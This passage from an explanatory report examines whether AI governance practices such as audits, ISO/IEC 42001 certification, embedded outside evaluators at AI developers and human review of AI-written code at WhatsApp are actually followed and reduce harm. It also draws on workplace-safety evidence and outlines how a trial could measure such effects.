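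Limited capacity is another obstacle. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an Agriculture Department official called the practice "untenable" after staff cuts. The Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the requirement dates from 2020. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, reports that agency officials could not determine why, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reported in September that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

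### Audits, certificates and outside evaluators

Checking whether people follow a practice requires examining the evidence their work leaves. An internal auditor at the retailer could start with the approval log. If one employee approved 240 large refunds between two and three o'clock, and a careful review takes two minutes, reviewing them all carefully would have taken eight hours, so most of them can't have been carefully reviewed. Someone who only checked that the policy, training record and log existed would miss this. An internal auditor can see nearly everything, but works for the company and may hesitate to embarrass it.

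To certify an organisation, for example to ISO/IEC 42001, auditors from an outside certification body first read its documents, then interview staff and examine a sample of records. They usually return every year for a shorter visit and repeat the full audit after three years. The organisation chooses and pays the certification body, which gives the body a reason not to be too strict.

Sampling also limits what the auditors can find. Suppose the retailer has 60 uses of generative AI and the records for six of them are false. If the auditors examine ten uses at random, they have about a 32% chance of missing all six. They can improve their odds by concentrating on uses that handle money or private data. A buyer can ask which uses they examined.

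Some developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

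The lack of a veto is a real gain, because readers would see only favourable reports if a company could block the others. The power to redact is harder to judge from outside. Evaluators can help by stating whether the missing material affects their conclusions, as the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in did. Scope matters just as much, because an evaluator who may examine only one week or one model can write an honest report that misses the problem. Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside a bank, but METR is there by agreement, without the legal authority that bank examiners have.

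These evaluators study developers. Their reports could help the retailer choose a model, but they won't show whether its own employees read refund claims.

### Evidence about harm from AI

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which leading AI developers set out how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues judged the effectiveness of these frameworks uncertain. Most were recent, there was little public information about compliance, and no standardised external audits existed. An earlier study found that AI companies kept some of their voluntary commitments much better than others.

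In February 2026, they also found a lack of evidence on how far safeguards reduce risk in real use, including at small and medium-sized companies, and thought it was too early to assess the effects of new laws such as the EU AI Act. The embedded evaluators who arrived in the autumn may supply some of the missing information, but each company has negotiated its own terms, so there is still no standard audit.

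### WhatsApp's AI coding tools

*WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more detailed accounts from a single company. It covers 25 months in which AI tools wrote or revised parts of the software for WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. All eight authors are Meta employees describing their own system, so they had reason to present it favourably, although they also report failures.

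The work at WhatsApp began with its long list of privacy requirements, which different teams often word differently. A language model matched the requirements to existing automatic checks and proposed each match for a person to approve. The share of requirements with an automatic check rose from 15% to 53%. By September 2025, engineers had accepted more than 3,000 AI-written code changes across all kinds of work.

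The AI's repairs went into the code more often when a dedicated team reviewed them. For two kinds of repair reviewed this way, 83% and 87% of the changes that nobody had edited went in. For a third kind, the requests went to whichever engineers owned the affected code, who often ignored them, and only 31% went in. The repairs also differed in other ways, so the reviewing arrangement may not explain the whole gap, but the result fits the case for giving each system a named owner.

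Mao and colleagues saw reviewers misjudge their responsibility for AI changes. Some approved the changes as if they were harmless and nobody would blame the reviewer for the result. Others felt liable for everything that might follow, which gave them a reason to avoid complicated changes. The team recommends an explicit rule that reviewers are responsible for what they approve. It also used four levels of autonomy, from letting the AI act alone on low-risk tasks to having it assist a person on important ones.

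They report that engineers accepted about 60% of AI changes as they were and revised the other 40%, and they describe this split as consistent across tasks. Their detailed figures vary more. People left 108 of the 290 privacy changes unedited, or 37%. In one large clean-up, they left 252 of 564 accepted changes unedited, or 45%. A company that planned its reviewers' hours around the 60% figure could end up short of staff.

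None of this measures harm. Having an automatic check for a requirement doesn't show that a privacy violation was prevented, and an accepted change can still contain a mistake. Mao and colleagues say that AI-written and human-written code had equivalent bug rates, but give no numbers. They acknowledge that they chose tasks that looked feasible and valuable, which may make the AI seem more effective than it would on a random selection. The case shows that a large company can run reviews, action limits and audit trails while its use of AI grows quickly, but not how many failures those controls prevented, because WhatsApp had no comparison group without them.

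### What workplace safety standards achieved

Other fields have had longer to study whether management standards reduce harm. OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, required procedures rather than results, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. The study included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, a standards body that sells certification.

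Certified workplaces were safer, but part of the reason was selection. Workplaces that sought a certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. The researchers therefore matched each certified workplace with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to seek certification, and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. This is called a difference-in-differences method. Invented numbers show why it matters:

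| Workplaces | Injuries a year before | Injuries a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 10 | 6 |
| Matched, uncertified | 10 | 7.5 |
| All uncertified | 15 | 12 |

Injuries fell to 6 at the certified workplaces and to 7.5 at the matched ones, so the certified figure was only 20% lower. Comparing the certified workplaces with all the others afterwards would overstate the reduction as 50%. Looking only at the certified group would overstate it as 40%, because injuries also fell at the matched workplaces.

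The real estimate was also 20%, with a 24% reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work. Matching can't remove every difference. A new factory manager who cares about safety might seek a certificate and replace a dangerous machine in the same year, and replacing the machine would explain some of the reduction. Selection can also have the opposite effect if firms with bad accident records seek certificates to reassure customers. An earlier review, the Institute for Work & Health's *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007), found mostly favourable results but too few good studies to recommend any particular system.

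The 20% estimate is the best reason here to expect that a management standard can do more than produce paperwork, but it would be a mistake to apply the number to AI. Employers in the United States record injuries under common rules, and an injured worker is usually easy to identify, whereas a customer whom an AI assistant wrongly refuses may never realise the refusal was wrong. A rented model also changes more often than a factory's machines, so an AI procedure can go out of date much faster.

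### Objections to the frameworks

The NIST framework is voluntary, so a careless company can ignore it, as critics point out, though the company may still face a lawsuit like Jake Moffatt's or a customer who insists on certification. The federal record also suggests that binding rules are not enough unless somebody imposes a consequence for breaking them, since Homeland Security missed a mandatory deadline by three months and kept running its tools. In Australia, a report on the government's AI transparency policy recommended considering what should happen when agencies don't comply (reported in Region, 2026).

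A second complaint is that the actions are vague and give no numbers for the thresholds they call for. This is partly justified, particularly where a vague term such as "principal basis" decides whether any safeguards apply. But NIST could hardly set one error limit for both a recipe assistant and a medical assistant, and others can write more specific versions. Barrett and colleagues reduce their long guidance to nine high-priority steps, which they treat as the minimum for developers of general-purpose models, though even these leave each developer to choose its own risk thresholds.

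Paper compliance is the most serious problem, because it can make an organisation look safer than it is. The Australian report recommended revising the standard for transparency statements so that agencies could not meet it with statements that contain no meaningful information. Documents are still worth having. Reporters could see that Homeland Security had deleted safeguards only because it had published the earlier version, and an internal auditor needs a written rule to compare with the approval log. An organisation can make its paperwork harder to fake by asking for results, such as how many planted false claims the reviewers caught, rather than whether a review process exists.

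Following the practices also takes up small organisations' time. If the six-person furniture shop spent one hour on each of the 212 actions in the Generative AI Profile, the work would take one employee more than five weeks. NIST doesn't expect this, and a shop whose assistant only answers questions about returns could choose 20 actions and finish in half a week. But choosing the right 20 takes knowledge the shop may not have. A trade association or the firm that built the assistant could choose them for hundreds of shops at once. A shop that can't carry out the checks a powerful assistant needs should use a less powerful one.

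### How a study could measure an effect

A trade association could find out more than any survey has about whether the practices are followed and reduce harm. Suppose several hundred member shops agree to adopt the same package of practices, including an impact assessment, a refund limit, a named owner and monthly reviews. The association can't train them all at once, so it draws lots to decide which shops start in January, April or July. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Every shop eventually gets the package, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Because the order is random, the most careful shops don't all go first.

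Outside reviewers would have to measure harm in the same way at every shop, before and after it adopts the practices. Otherwise, a shop that got better at finding harm could appear to be causing more of it. Suppose a shop wrongly refuses 50 customers a month, of whom ten complain. After it adopts the practices, it wrongly refuses only 40, but its new monthly review finds 30 of them. Recorded harm has tripled, although actual harm has fallen by a fifth. To avoid this problem, reviewers should examine a random sample of claims from each shop without knowing whether it has adopted the practices. They should also check whether the shop carries out the practices, so that if harm doesn't fall, they can tell whether the practices were ineffective or weren't followed.

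The study would need to be large. If 2% of conversations lead to a wrong decision, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.6% would require reviewing about 17,000 conversations with the package and as many without it. The number needed might be three times as high, because conversations at the same shop share staff and policy and so tend to go wrong together. Such a study would be impractical for rare harms. Detecting a halving of address disclosures from one in 100,000 conversations would take about 4.7 million conversations in each group, so researchers would have to count near-misses or test the barriers directly instead.

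Governments could test whether their safeguards reduce harm without running a trial, by comparing uses just above the high-impact threshold with similar uses just below it. This works only if agencies can't choose how their uses are classified. If an agency moved its most troublesome system below the threshold to avoid the requirements, the safeguards would look useful even if they did nothing. Independent officials would have to classify the uses, and agencies would have to keep the earlier records when a classification changes.
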